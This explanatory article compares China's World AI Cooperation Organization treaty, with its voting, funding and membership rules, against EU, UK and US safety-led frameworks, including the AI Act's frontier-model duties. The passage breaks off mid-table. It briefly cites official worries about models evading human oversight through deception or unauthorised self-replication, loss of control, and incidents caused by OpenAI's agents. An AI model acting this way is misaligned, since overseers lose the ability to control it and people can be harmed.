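# Competing national approaches to global AI governance: China's World AI Cooperation Organization and Western safety-led frameworks

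## Two approaches to international AI governance

International AI governance is the set of laws, institutions and agreements through which governments try to steer artificial intelligence across borders. Since 2023 it has followed two main approaches. China has founded an intergovernmental body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which is open to every state and focuses on access to training, computing power and models that anyone can download. The European Union, the United Kingdom and, less consistently, the United States have focused mostly on testing the most capable AI models and on requiring or persuading their developers to manage the risks. WAICO is separate from the World AI Conference (WAIC), an annual event in Shanghai where China's premier proposed the organisation in 2025.

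### Two problems, two kinds of institution

Some governments worry most about what advanced models could do. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the abilities of frontier models could lead to "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not. They singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and said the matter was urgent because nobody fully understands what these models can do, which makes their dangers hard to predict (UK government, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). Six months later in Seoul, ministers were more specific, describing models that could help people make or obtain chemical or biological weapons,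 and models that could evade human oversight, for instance through deception or by replicating without permission (Australian government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024).

A government that takes the safety-led approach has to find out what a given model can do. It needs safety evaluations, which are structured tests of whether a model has a dangerous ability or behaves unsafely, and a safety institute, a government-backed body that tests advanced models and develops ways of testing them. The British government told the UK Parliament that it had launched the world's first safety institute. That body is now called the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Testing changes nothing unless the government also has some influence over the developer, through a law or at least a promise by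 the company. This approach does not need a large membership, because few companies train frontier models and a hundred more member states would add little testing skill or access to unreleased models.

Other governments start from the AI divide, the gap between countries with computing power, models and skilled people and those without. President Xi Jinping presented WAICO as China's answer to the Global South, a loose term for the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the same audience that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. The Trump administration also recognises the gap. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios, who heads the White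 House's science and technology office, described developing countries as falling behind because they lack finance and technical skill.

The usual remedy is capacity building, which means providing training, equipment and advice to help a country develop, use and regulate AI. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, includes joint laboratories, training programmes and shared datasets. An institution with this purpose wants many members because many countries are short of engineers and computing power, and the help has to reach each of them.

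It also has reason to avoid a values condition, which would require states to share certain political values, such as democracy or human rights, before joining. China took that position early. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) claimed that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI "regardless of their size, strength, or social system", and opposed exclusive groups with ideological boundaries. At Seoul, by contrast, the leaders of ten countries and the EU called for cooperation to "protect and promote democratic values", though they stated this as a purpose and did not make it a condition of entry. The Chinese initiative also counts democracy among humanity's common values, so the disagreement is over who judges whether a state upholds it.

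Open-weight models create a conflict between governments' aims of controlling their own technology and preventing misuse. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and alter it. People often call such models open-source, though their developers usually withhold the training data and code. These models may appeal to a government that wants control over its own technology. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) makes this case for the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek, as an alternative to a contract with an American provider. A government worried about misuse may object that a developer cannot recall a model once people have copied it, or stop them from removing its safeguards. The United States shares this caution only in part. The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) backed open-weight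 models, partly because many businesses and governments hold data too sensitive to send to an outside vendor.

### Treaties, laws, promises and declarations

Governments and companies have used four kinds of instruments, and comparing a strong text of one kind with a weak text of another can easily mislead.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Whom it binds in law | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty organisation | States, by signing and usually ratifying an agreement | Its member states | WAICO |
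| Binding law | A legislature | Companies and people within its reach | The EU's AI Act |
| Voluntary commitment | Companies, often at a government's urging | Nobody | The Frontier AI Safety Commitments made at Seoul |
| Summit declaration | Governments at a meeting | Nobody | The Bletchley Declaration |

*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. A treaty organisation of this kind can outlast the ministers who founded it, but it has no authority over companies unless its members grant it some. A single legislature can act alone and punish companies that break its laws. However, a company that neither operates nor sells in the legislature's territory can usually ignore those laws.

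Voluntary commitments can be stricter on paper than either. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen organisations promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. But the companies set those thresholds themselves, with input from their home governments "as appropriate", and the text provides no penalty for a company that breaks its commitments. The broader term "developer commitment" covers any promise by an AI company about how it will assess and limit risk, whether voluntary or required by law.

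A summit declaration has no legal force. It mostly serves to settle a common vocabulary and give officials a reason to keep meeting. At the Bletchley summit, governments promised to support an international research network on frontier AI safety, while accepting that their policies might differ according to national circumstances and law.

### From Bletchley to Shanghai, 2023 to 2026

China published its Global AI Governance Initiative on 20 October 2023, less than two weeks before the Bletchley summit of 1–2 November. The initiative overlaps with the declaration issued at Bletchley. China called for open-source access, tests graded by risk level, human control of AI, and talks at the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI. The governments at Bletchley, including China and the United States, focused mostly on frontier risk but also endorsed capacity building for developing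 countries.

The Seoul summit of 21–22 May 2024 produced more detailed texts than the previous summit. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration, which supported safety institutes, and another 17 countries joined the ministers' statement on severe risks. China had signed the previous summit's declaration but appears on neither list of signatories from Seoul, although the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that Chinese officials, academics and companies attended in person. One Chinese company, Zhipu, was among the sixteen that signed the safety commitments, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*.

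In July 2025 the two largest AI powers published rival plans three days apart. In its plan of 23 July, the Trump administration called for less regulation at home, exports of American technology to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", and a campaign against Chinese influence in international bodies. On 26 July Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation at the Shanghai conference (China Daily, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, 2025). The conference also adopted the Global AI Governance Action Plan, whose thirteen points include making the UN the "main channel" for global digital governance.

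The law and policy forum Just Security cautioned against drawing too sharp a contrast between the two plans. It noted that the Chinese plan came from the conference and not directly from the government, so it is better evidence of where Chinese policy is heading than of what officials must do. It also noted that the plans converge in three core areas of AI policy. The texts of both plans support open models and call for work on evaluating AI risks.

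A year later, on 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement founding WAICO. The next day, Chinese government departments issued another plan, with measures on data, computing power and open-source development. The Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) presents the plan as a way to narrow the global divide. Indonesia, one of WAICO's founding members, had also attended the Bletchley summit and signed the ministers' statement at Seoul, so at least one country has taken part in both efforts.

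### What "Western" and "safety-led" leave out

A safety-led framework is a set of laws, institutes and commitments whose main purpose is to find and limit the dangers of advanced AI models. The common label "Western" is a poor geographic description of these frameworks, since Japan, South Korea and Singapore signed the leaders' declaration at Seoul, and Kenya, Rwanda and the United Arab Emirates signed the ministers' statement. The label is even less accurate as a description of a single policy.

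The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places legal duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, wherever they are headquartered. The United Kingdom has no dedicated AI law. It tests models instead, relying heavily on its institute's expertise and on developers' willingness to cooperate.

The United States is difficult to classify because it is home to most frontier developers (nine of the sixteen signatories of the Seoul commitments are American), but its government has opposed global rules. The Biden administration took part at Bletchley and signed at Seoul. The Trump administration rescinded Biden's main executive order on AI, and in February 2026 Kratsios told the New Delhi summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Xi took the more safety-led position when he and Trump met in Shenzhen that November. He called for the technology to stay under human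 control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

Still, American policy is less hostile to safety work than the speeches suggest. Washington most firmly rejects an international authority, which leaves room for tests and rules of its own. The 2025 action plan assigned CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. The United States signed the New Delhi summit's declaration, as Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* noted, after staying out of the Paris summit's statement a year earlier. Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) reported that by May 2026 the White House was arguing over how to regulate the release of new models, after more than a year of denouncing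 such rules. California, Illinois and New York have passed laws that make leading developers disclose how they test for catastrophic risks, according to *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* (2026).

Domestically, China has required many companies since August 2023 to pass a security assessment before they offer generative AI to the public. In July 2026 it also promised faster work on standards and a trial of ethics reviews, according to the Shanghai government's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026). Chinese officials and British testers do not always mean the same thing by safety. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, and China's rules on generative AI also control political content. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, argues that Beijing governs AI to entrench state control and wants other countries to adopt the same norms. This claim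 about motive is harder to check than the existence of the rules, but it shows why counting each side's safety rules would be a poor way to compare the two approaches. They differ in emphasis. China's international offer puts access first, while the EU and the UK put the control of dangerous models first, though each side also does some work on the other's priority.

### The kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on how well either approach works. Founding texts show what governments agreed to do and what they left out. Comparative studies can reveal differences in institutions' membership, powers and design. Company conduct shows whether developers keep their promises when doing so takes extra time or money. Model tests measure what particular versions of a model can do and how well their safeguards hold. Usage figures show how widely people download or run a model, which indicates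 its reach but is a poor guide to its benefits.

Records of delivered programmes show which training and equipment arrived and which governments only announced. Votes, signatures and joint statements show where governments are willing to agree in public. Theory, especially the idea of a regime complex, can suggest the conditions under which rival institutions coexist. A regime complex is a set of overlapping international bodies that govern the same issue, with none in charge of the others.

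## What the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization says

The agreement establishes WAICO to spread AI technology among its members and coordinate their policies. A Council of member states runs the organisation and can decide by a two-thirds vote when members cannot reach consensus. WAICO's listed functions do not include inspecting AI companies, testing their models or imposing duties on them. The agreement takes effect after three states ratify it, and China was the first to do so, in November 2026.

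### Purposes and functions

Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean, went through the main articles in a commentary of August 2026. Under Article 2, WAICO has four purposes:

- to develop and apply human-centred AI that is available to all
- to expand international cooperation and create an open, fair and non-discriminatory environment for developing AI
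- to narrow the AI divide by making AI technologies and services easier to obtain
- to address AI's risks collectively and promote AI that is safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy

A communications body of former Soviet states gives a similar but shorter list in RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026).

Article 3 lists what WAICO should do to achieve these purposes. It should run a platform that matches supply and demand among its members, and help them build capacity. It should align their AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and share good practice. Its remaining functions are to encourage joint research and an open-source ecosystem, promote global AI governance that converges with the UN's work, and cooperate with other international organisations.

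Three of these functions directly serve access: the platform, capacity building and open source. No function deals specifically with risk, so a member that wanted WAICO to work on dangerous models would have to rely on the general language about governance rules and good practice. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, published by SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China, shows the same imbalance. It lists capacity building, the matching platform and support for the UN as WAICO's three work priorities, and places risk among the organisation's general aims.

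The matching platform is the most commercial part of the design. A health ministry might use it to find a diagnostic tool offered by a company in another member state. SESEC connects the platform with "AI+", the Chinese policy of spreading AI through existing industries, and notes that most members have limited technical capabilities. Chinese companies would therefore probably be among the main suppliers. Buyers could still benefit, especially if the products are cheap and they can compare several offers. Much depends on who may list products and who checks them, and Magliveras describes no rules on either.

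WAICO's work on standards could matter more in the long run. Technical standards determine whether one country's systems work with another's, and a government that has built its services around one set may find it expensive to switch. When China first proposed the organisation, Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* described it as a body that would set global AI standards. The signed agreement gives WAICO the narrower role of aligning and coordinating its members' standards. But if most members have no standards of their own, alignment may in practice mean adopting China's. SESEC treats this as an open question, and it will remain one until WAICO produces its first technical documents.

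Article 3 also limits WAICO to civilian AI, a limit that does not appear among the purposes in Article 2. The exclusion is common (the EU's AI Act also exempts military systems), and it probably made the agreement easier for countries with large armed forces to sign. However, the same general-purpose model can help a hospital write software and help an army find weaknesses in an enemy's network. WAICO's members will have to decide whether to classify cooperation on such a model by who receives it, what the recipients say they will use it for, or what it can do.

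### How the text grew out of earlier Chinese proposals

Most of the agreement's ideas appeared in Chinese policy documents between 2023 and 2025. SESEC traces the agreement to the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, particularly its principles of respecting national sovereignty and treating AI as a public good that should narrow the divide between countries. The Initiative also opposed technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures that obstruct other countries' AI development. China has often made this complaint about American export controls on advanced chips, which probably explains why Article 2 refers to a "non-discriminatory" environment. The agreement offers no obvious remedy to a member that suffers discrimination.

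Premier Li Qiang's July 2025 proposal turned the general call for an institution into a plan for a specific one. China Daily reported that Li presented it as part of an effort to make AI development and governance open, inclusive and equitable. That month's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua News Agency, 2025) opens by describing AI as a potential "international public good" that also brings unprecedented risks. It covers infrastructure, data, energy and the use of AI in public services in much more detail than the Initiative did.

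| Subject | 2023 Initiative | 2025 Action Plan | 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Equal rights to develop and use AI | Joint laboratories, training and shared datasets | Capacity building and a matching platform |
| Open source | Support for sharing AI knowledge and open-source technology | Open-source communities that cross borders | Joint work on an open-source ecosystem |
| Standards | Norms and standards based on broad consensus | Work through existing international standards bodies | Alignment of members' rules and standards |
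| Risk testing | Tests graded by level of risk | A system for testing and evaluating risk, with sharing of information on threats | No testing function |
| United Nations | UN talks on an institution to govern AI | The UN as the "main channel" | An independent organisation that seeks convergence with the UN process |

All three documents treat access and open source in much the same way, but only the two earlier ones call for risk testing. The 2025 plan also called for emergency response arrangements, while the agreement includes only a general purpose of addressing risk. China may have decided that testing belongs with national governments, or that a clause on testing would put off countries that joined for technology and training. It may also have wanted to keep foreign inspectors away from Chinese companies. The published texts do not show which explanation is right.

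China first proposed talks at the UN, but then founded WAICO outside it. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the organisation follows the purposes of the UN Charter, but WAICO is not a UN agency, and the UN has no authority over its decisions. Going outside the UN let China start with willing governments and avoid negotiating with the United States, but it also left WAICO with less legitimacy than a UN negotiation would have given it. Magliveras describes WAICO as multilateral in nature but devised, and so far carried out, by one state.

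Xi Jinping spoke in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the day after the signing, so his speech is better evidence of how China wants other governments to understand the agreement than of where its wording came from. He said that AI development should be a "symphony of global collaboration", not a "solo performance" by one country, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage*. He also raised four problems: how people should live with thinking machines, how to keep decisions secure when algorithms take part in them, how to handle ethical problems through governance that adapts to the technology, and how to bring AI to everyone while the divide is widening. The agreement gives WAICO detailed functions for only the last. WAICO could discuss the other three under its general mandate on governance, but it has no particular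 tools for them.

### The Council and its voting rule

Under Article 5, WAICO has only two main organs, a Council and a Secretariat. The Council makes the decisions, and the Secretariat carries them out. The Council meets in plenary session every year and elects a chairperson "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". The agreement does not define the chairperson's powers, and Magliveras presumes that the Council will settle them in its rules of procedure. The Council can also create subsidiary bodies and working groups, which gives it some room to take on new tasks without changing the treaty.

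Under Article 7, the Council has a quorum when at least two-thirds of all member states attend. Those present must first try to decide by consensus. If they cannot reach it "after every effort has been exhausted", a proposal passes if two-thirds of the members present and voting support it.

Both fractions round up to the next whole state. With 29 members, two-thirds is 19.33, so the quorum is 20. If exactly 20 attend and all of them vote, two-thirds of 20 is 13.33, so a proposal needs 14 votes.

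| Member states | Quorum | Votes needed if only the quorum attends and all vote | Votes needed if every member votes | Votes that block a proposal if every member votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |

Magliveras gives a lower figure for the case of 29 members, writing that "the positive vote of any 13 members will carry the decision". This is an arithmetical error, since 13 out of 20 is 65 per cent, just short of two-thirds. Thirteen votes would be enough if one of the 20 states abstained and the Council treated abstaining states as not voting. The UN General Assembly follows that practice, but WAICO's Council could choose another in its rules of procedure.

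The same correction applies if the organisation has three members. Magliveras warns that two states could then form a quorum and one vote could carry a decision. But if both states vote, one vote is only half, so both must agree. One vote is enough only if the other state abstains and abstentions do not count. The larger worry is still valid, because two governments could take decisions for a body that presents itself as a world organisation.

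Abstentions could also matter in a larger Council. The wording that Magliveras quotes sets a minimum attendance but no minimum number of votes in favour. If 20 of 29 members attend and eight abstain, only twelve states vote, and eight of them can pass a proposal. That is little more than a quarter of the membership. Such a vote may never happen, since governments that disliked a proposal could vote against it, and diplomats usually try to avoid narrow results. Still, the Council could easily prevent it by requiring a minimum number of votes in favour.

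Magliveras describes no veto and no extra votes for large countries, so the other members can formally outvote China. With 29 states voting, China would need nine allies to block a proposal. Its influence will probably come more from being the host country and having more advanced AI companies than any other founding member. It may also supply much of the money and training. A government that hopes to receive computing power from China has reason to hesitate before voting against it, even though Article 7 allows it to.

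The requirement to seek consensus first gives small states some protection, since a proposal's supporters must at least negotiate with them. The rules of procedure will matter nearly as much as the voting fraction, because how much protection small states get depends on who decides that "every effort" has failed. If the chairperson can declare this after an hour, the majority has most of the power, but if any member can insist on further talks, a single government could hold up a decision for months.

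### Money and gifts

WAICO can draw on three sources of income under Article 9. Its members pay annual contributions. Governments, international organisations, companies, individuals and other bodies can give money or other assistance. WAICO can also earn "lawful revenue generated from cooperative projects", which Magliveras takes to mean that it may sell services to members, other states or international organisations.

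The Council sets members' contributions on a scale based on their classes in the Universal Postal Union (UPU), the UN agency that coordinates international mail. Magliveras counts ten classes, plus one for the least developed countries. The UPU assigns each class a number of contribution units. An organisation that uses such a system can calculate what each member owes by dividing its budget by the total number of units and multiplying the result by the member's own units.

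Suppose, for illustration, that WAICO has a budget of $10 million and its members hold 250 units in total, so each unit costs $40,000. A member with 50 units would owe $2 million, and a member with a tenth of a unit would owe $4,000. The first would pay 500 times as much as the second, though each has one vote. The actual amounts could differ a good deal from the postal scale, because the Council may also consider a country's level of development and ability to pay.

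Before WAICO, the Asian-Pacific Postal Union (APPU), a regional body, also based its members' dues on their UPU classes, until 2018, according to its *Development of Financial Contributions System* (2025). It later had trouble deciding how little its smallest payers should owe. In APPU's *Interim Contribution Unit* (2025), officials preferred a quarter-unit class to the UPU's tenth-of-a-unit class, because a tenth would understate the benefits that small members received and because other members had to make up the difference. In the invented example above, a quarter unit would cost a small WAICO member about $10,000. That is a trivial sum for an organisation of this size, but dozens of members may qualify for a discount, and each reduction raises the price of a unit for everyone else.

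Magliveras finds it unclear why WAICO's founders chose the postal model. They may have done so partly for convenience, since almost every country already has a UPU class and they did not have to negotiate a new scale. The UPU's wider finances also resemble those in Article 9. Besides its members' dues, the UPU receives voluntary contributions, fees for products and payments for the services of specialised bodies called cooperatives. WAICO's Council could set up similar bodies, paid for by the members that use them.

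The Council must approve any gift, and the gift must not "prejudice, restrict, distort, or alter" WAICO's purposes, objectives or functions. This would rule out a donation from a company that demanded a change in WAICO's policy. It is harder to say whether it would rule out a cloud-computing company paying for a training course taught entirely on its own products. The course would serve WAICO's purpose of widening access, but it would also create future customers for the donor, which might then offer its services through WAICO's matching platform. Magliveras reports no limit on the size of gifts, no duty to publish them and no ban on gifts from suppliers.

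The Council could add such rules to the financial regulations it must adopt under Article 9. The World Health Organization set a precedent by refusing to deal with the tobacco and arms industries. An equivalent rule for WAICO would be awkward to write, because AI companies are the most likely donors and the most useful partners. A more practical rule might require WAICO to disclose every gift and bar donors from judging bids on projects they helped fund.

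Article 9 lists governments among the possible donors, and Magliveras presumes that this means the governments of non-members. If the Council decides that it includes members, China could give far more than its share of the dues. WAICO could then offer much more than its poorer members could afford by themselves, but it would also depend on China's continued goodwill. Outsiders may therefore learn more about WAICO's independence from the size of China's voluntary contributions than from the formal scale of dues.

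### Joining, starting and leaving

Article 10 opens membership to all states and sets no political or technical criteria, which fits China's long-standing opposition to values conditions. But the Council must approve each application, so existing members could still keep a country out for political reasons. If the ordinary voting rule applies to admissions, ten opponents could block an applicant when 29 members vote.

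The Council may grant observer status to any non-member state or intergovernmental organisation, according to SESEC. The European Union is not a state, so it can probably take part only as an observer, although its member countries could apply to join individually. Magliveras doubts that countries with binding AI rules of their own will ever want to join. But the articles he describes do not require members to give up their domestic laws, so the obstacle seems to be more political than legal.

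After the ceremony, eight more countries joined the original 29, bringing SESEC's count to 37, and by November Chinese officials gave the number as 38. SESEC describes the later countries as acceding, but they more likely signed the agreement late, since accession goes through the Council, which could not yet meet, and since China counts all 38 as founding members. Either way, "founding member" is for now a diplomatic description. A country that has signed a treaty but not ratified it must normally avoid defeating the treaty's purpose, but it does not yet have to pay dues or carry out the other obligations.

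Article 15 brings the agreement into force after only three ratifications, so WAICO can start without a long wait while 38 governments consult their parliaments. But this means a handful of countries could make the decisions that shape the organisation. The first Council will have to adopt rules of procedure and financial regulations, settle the scale of contributions and probably choose the head of the Secretariat. Later members could change the rules, but only by consensus or a two-thirds majority. Governments with strong views about gifts or abstentions therefore have a reason to ratify early.

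China acted first, less than four months after the signing. On 6 November 2026 the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which exercises most of the legislature's powers between its annual sessions, decided to ratify the agreement, according to Beijing Daily's *Decision on Ratifying the Agreement Establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Economic Daily's *Action Is What Matters in Global AI Governance* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, presented the speed as a response to fragmented rules and the weak representation of developing countries. But a host government that wrote the original proposal would be expected to ratify quickly, so China's speed is little evidence of how enthusiastic the other 37 governments are.

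EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported on 10 November that China was the first founding member to approve the agreement, so WAICO needed two more ratifications before it could legally begin work. In Yicai's *Foreign Ministry: China Is First to Ratify the Agreement* (2026), ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun promised to turn WAICO into a working organisation and focus on practical cooperation with the Global South, but he named no secretary-general and gave no budget. SESEC had earlier reported that WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance. The lack of a budget is unsurprising because the Council has to set members' contributions and cannot do so until the agreement is in force.

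Under Article 17, a member can leave by giving at least a year's written notice. It must still meet the obligations it has already taken on, including unpaid dues. These are ordinary terms for an international organisation. The notice period gives WAICO some time to replace a departing member's money, but it would help little if China left. Magliveras thinks some countries may consider withdrawing if few others ratify, because a body with a handful of members would offer them little.

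### Missing powers, and whether the Council could make binding rules

WAICO's functions include no inspection powers comparable to those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose members have agreed to a statute that provides for inspectors with access to places, data and people. No WAICO member has to let the organisation examine a model before release, or report dangerous capabilities or accidents to it. The functions also place no duties on developers, such as setting a level of risk above which they will not release a model.

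WAICO could still do some safety work. Its purposes include addressing risks collectively, and its Council can create subsidiary bodies, so the Council could set up a working group on model testing. Members could then share methods or train officials to test models in local languages, which would be useful because many members now have nobody who can do such tests. But the group would depend on developers or governments volunteering their models, and it could do much more with open-weight models than with models a company keeps on its own servers.

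Magliveras suggests that WAICO might go further and produce "hard law" on AI, in the form of legally binding principles and guidelines, without needing another treaty. There is some support for this view, since Article 3 covers the alignment of governance rules and Article 7 lets a majority take decisions over a minority's objections. Lawyers also accept that an international organisation can have implied powers, which its treaty does not mention but which it needs to do its work.

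WAICO's functions are to align, coordinate, promote, encourage and share. It can do all of these with recommendations, which suggests that its decisions do not bind members that vote against them. When states want an organisation to have that power, they usually say so. Under the UN Charter, members agree to carry out the decisions of the Security Council. The constitution of the World Health Organization lets its assembly adopt regulations on certain health matters, which bind every member that does not opt out in time. Magliveras cites no such clause in the WAICO agreement. Countries that put so much weight on sovereignty would also be unlikely to give a two-thirds majority control over their AI laws without saying so.

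The Council can certainly bind members on WAICO's own affairs. Members must pay their contributions once it has set the scale, and its decisions on admissions and observers are also binding. But the more convincing reading of the agreement is that the Council can only recommend rules on how members regulate AI at home, and that members would have to accept them separately, through a new agreement or their own legislation, before they became binding.

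Recommendations can still have considerable effects. A government with few specialists might copy a WAICO guideline into its national law because writing its own would take years. The Council might also require products on the matching platform to meet a WAICO standard, and companies that wanted to sell there would then have to comply even though no law required it. Magliveras expects that WAICO's work could also influence UN discussions, and asks how a UN panel drafting a legal instrument on AI could ignore it. But Magliveras concedes that the UN's current initiatives cannot produce binding rules and that no treaty is under discussion there, so for now WAICO could influence only the wording of non-binding texts.

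Even a binding WAICO rule would apply to states and reach developers only through national law. China could enforce it against the Chinese companies that train frontier models. Brazil or Indonesia could enforce it against foreign companies that sell in their markets, if they had suitable laws and regulators able to apply them. The United States has not joined, so the rule would not oblige it to regulate the American companies that train most of the other frontier models.

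## What safety rules and commitments require of frontier developers

The European Union imposes the most detailed safety duties on frontier developers. Its AI Act requires them to test their most capable models, reduce the dangers they find, report serious incidents and guard the models against theft, or risk a fine. California and New York have passed laws that mostly require disclosure, while the US federal government relies on voluntary reviews and promises. China makes companies pass a security assessment before they offer generative AI to the public. The assessment deals mainly with the content a system produces, and China's detailed guidance on catastrophic risks is not binding.

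### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act requires any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market under its own name to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Developers of the most advanced models have further duties, because the Act treats those models as a source of "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives as examples chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. A developer that publishes its model's weights under a free licence is exempt from some of the paperwork, but not from the duties on systemic risk.

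The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. Its developer then has four duties under Article 55, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises as follows:

- evaluate the model in order to find and reduce systemic risks
- assess and mitigate those risks
- track and report serious incidents
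- keep the model secure against both cyberattacks and physical intrusion

These rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing and order a developer to reduce a risk. The Commission can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog. The percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

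The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, would not name the companies that received them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

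The Commission's strongest power is to take a model off the market. After OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) caused a series of incidents, a spokesman said on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, noted that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over particular incidents before. A recall would do little about copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

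The EU's Digital Omnibus amendments postponed many of the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). They did not postpone the duties on frontier models. They also gave the AI Office sole oversight of systems built by the developer of the underlying model, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) explains, so one regulator can examine both a chatbot and the model behind it.

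### From training to release under the Code of Practice

The Act's four duties are short and general. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), written by independent experts appointed by the Commission, turns them into a procedure in its chapter on safety and security. Signing the Code is voluntary, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the Act. Signatories get a recognised way to demonstrate compliance and less paperwork, but no formal presumption of compliance, which the Act reserves for official European standards. CSET therefore slightly overstates the Code's effect when it writes that regulators will presume that a company following the Code complies with the Act.

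Most large American developers signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The first list of signatories included no Chinese company.

Suppose that an American company with a turnover of €2 billion plans a model with 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns during training. It will train the model on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common estimate puts training computation at six operations per parameter per token, two to produce a prediction and four to correct the parameters afterwards:

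6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 operations

The total is 1.8 times the EU's threshold, so the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk.

The company can do this calculation before training starts. Once it knows that the model will cross the threshold, it has two weeks to notify the Commission. It may argue that the model is harmless despite its size, but the model keeps its status unless the Commission agrees. Under the Code, the company then has four weeks to finish a safety and security framework, and must finish it at least two weeks before release. The framework sets out how the company will measure each risk, what level it will accept, and who is responsible. The AI Office receives a full copy within five business days.

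**During training**, the company runs lighter tests at points it has chosen in advance. It might test the model after every 5 × 10^24 operations, which would give it three checks before training ends. It must also protect the parameters from theft, including by its own staff. This matters well before release because someone who steals a half-trained model can finish training it elsewhere.

The full assessment before release begins with four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The company must also look for other risks. For each one, it describes how harm could occur, tests the model and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. Testers must try hard to bring out the model's abilities, for instance by giving it tools, because a badly run test can make a dangerous model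 look weak. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

For example, the company might consider the risk of cyberattacks unacceptable if a model can break into a well-defended network without expert help. If tests put the model just below that level, the company has to allow a safety margin for errors in the tests and for what users may discover later. It could train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor accounts for suspicious activity or offer the strongest version only to customers it has checked. If the risk remains unacceptable despite these measures, the company must not release the model.

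Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model too. A company can do without them if the model is no more dangerous than one that has already passed a full assessment, or if the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

At release, the company gives the AI Office a model report with the test results and its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. A company acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version first. The public may see only a summary, which the Code requires only where it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

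After releasing a model, the company monitors how people use it and updates its report at least every six months while the model is among its most capable, with some exceptions. The deadline for first reporting a serious incident depends on the harm.

| Serious incident involving the model | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
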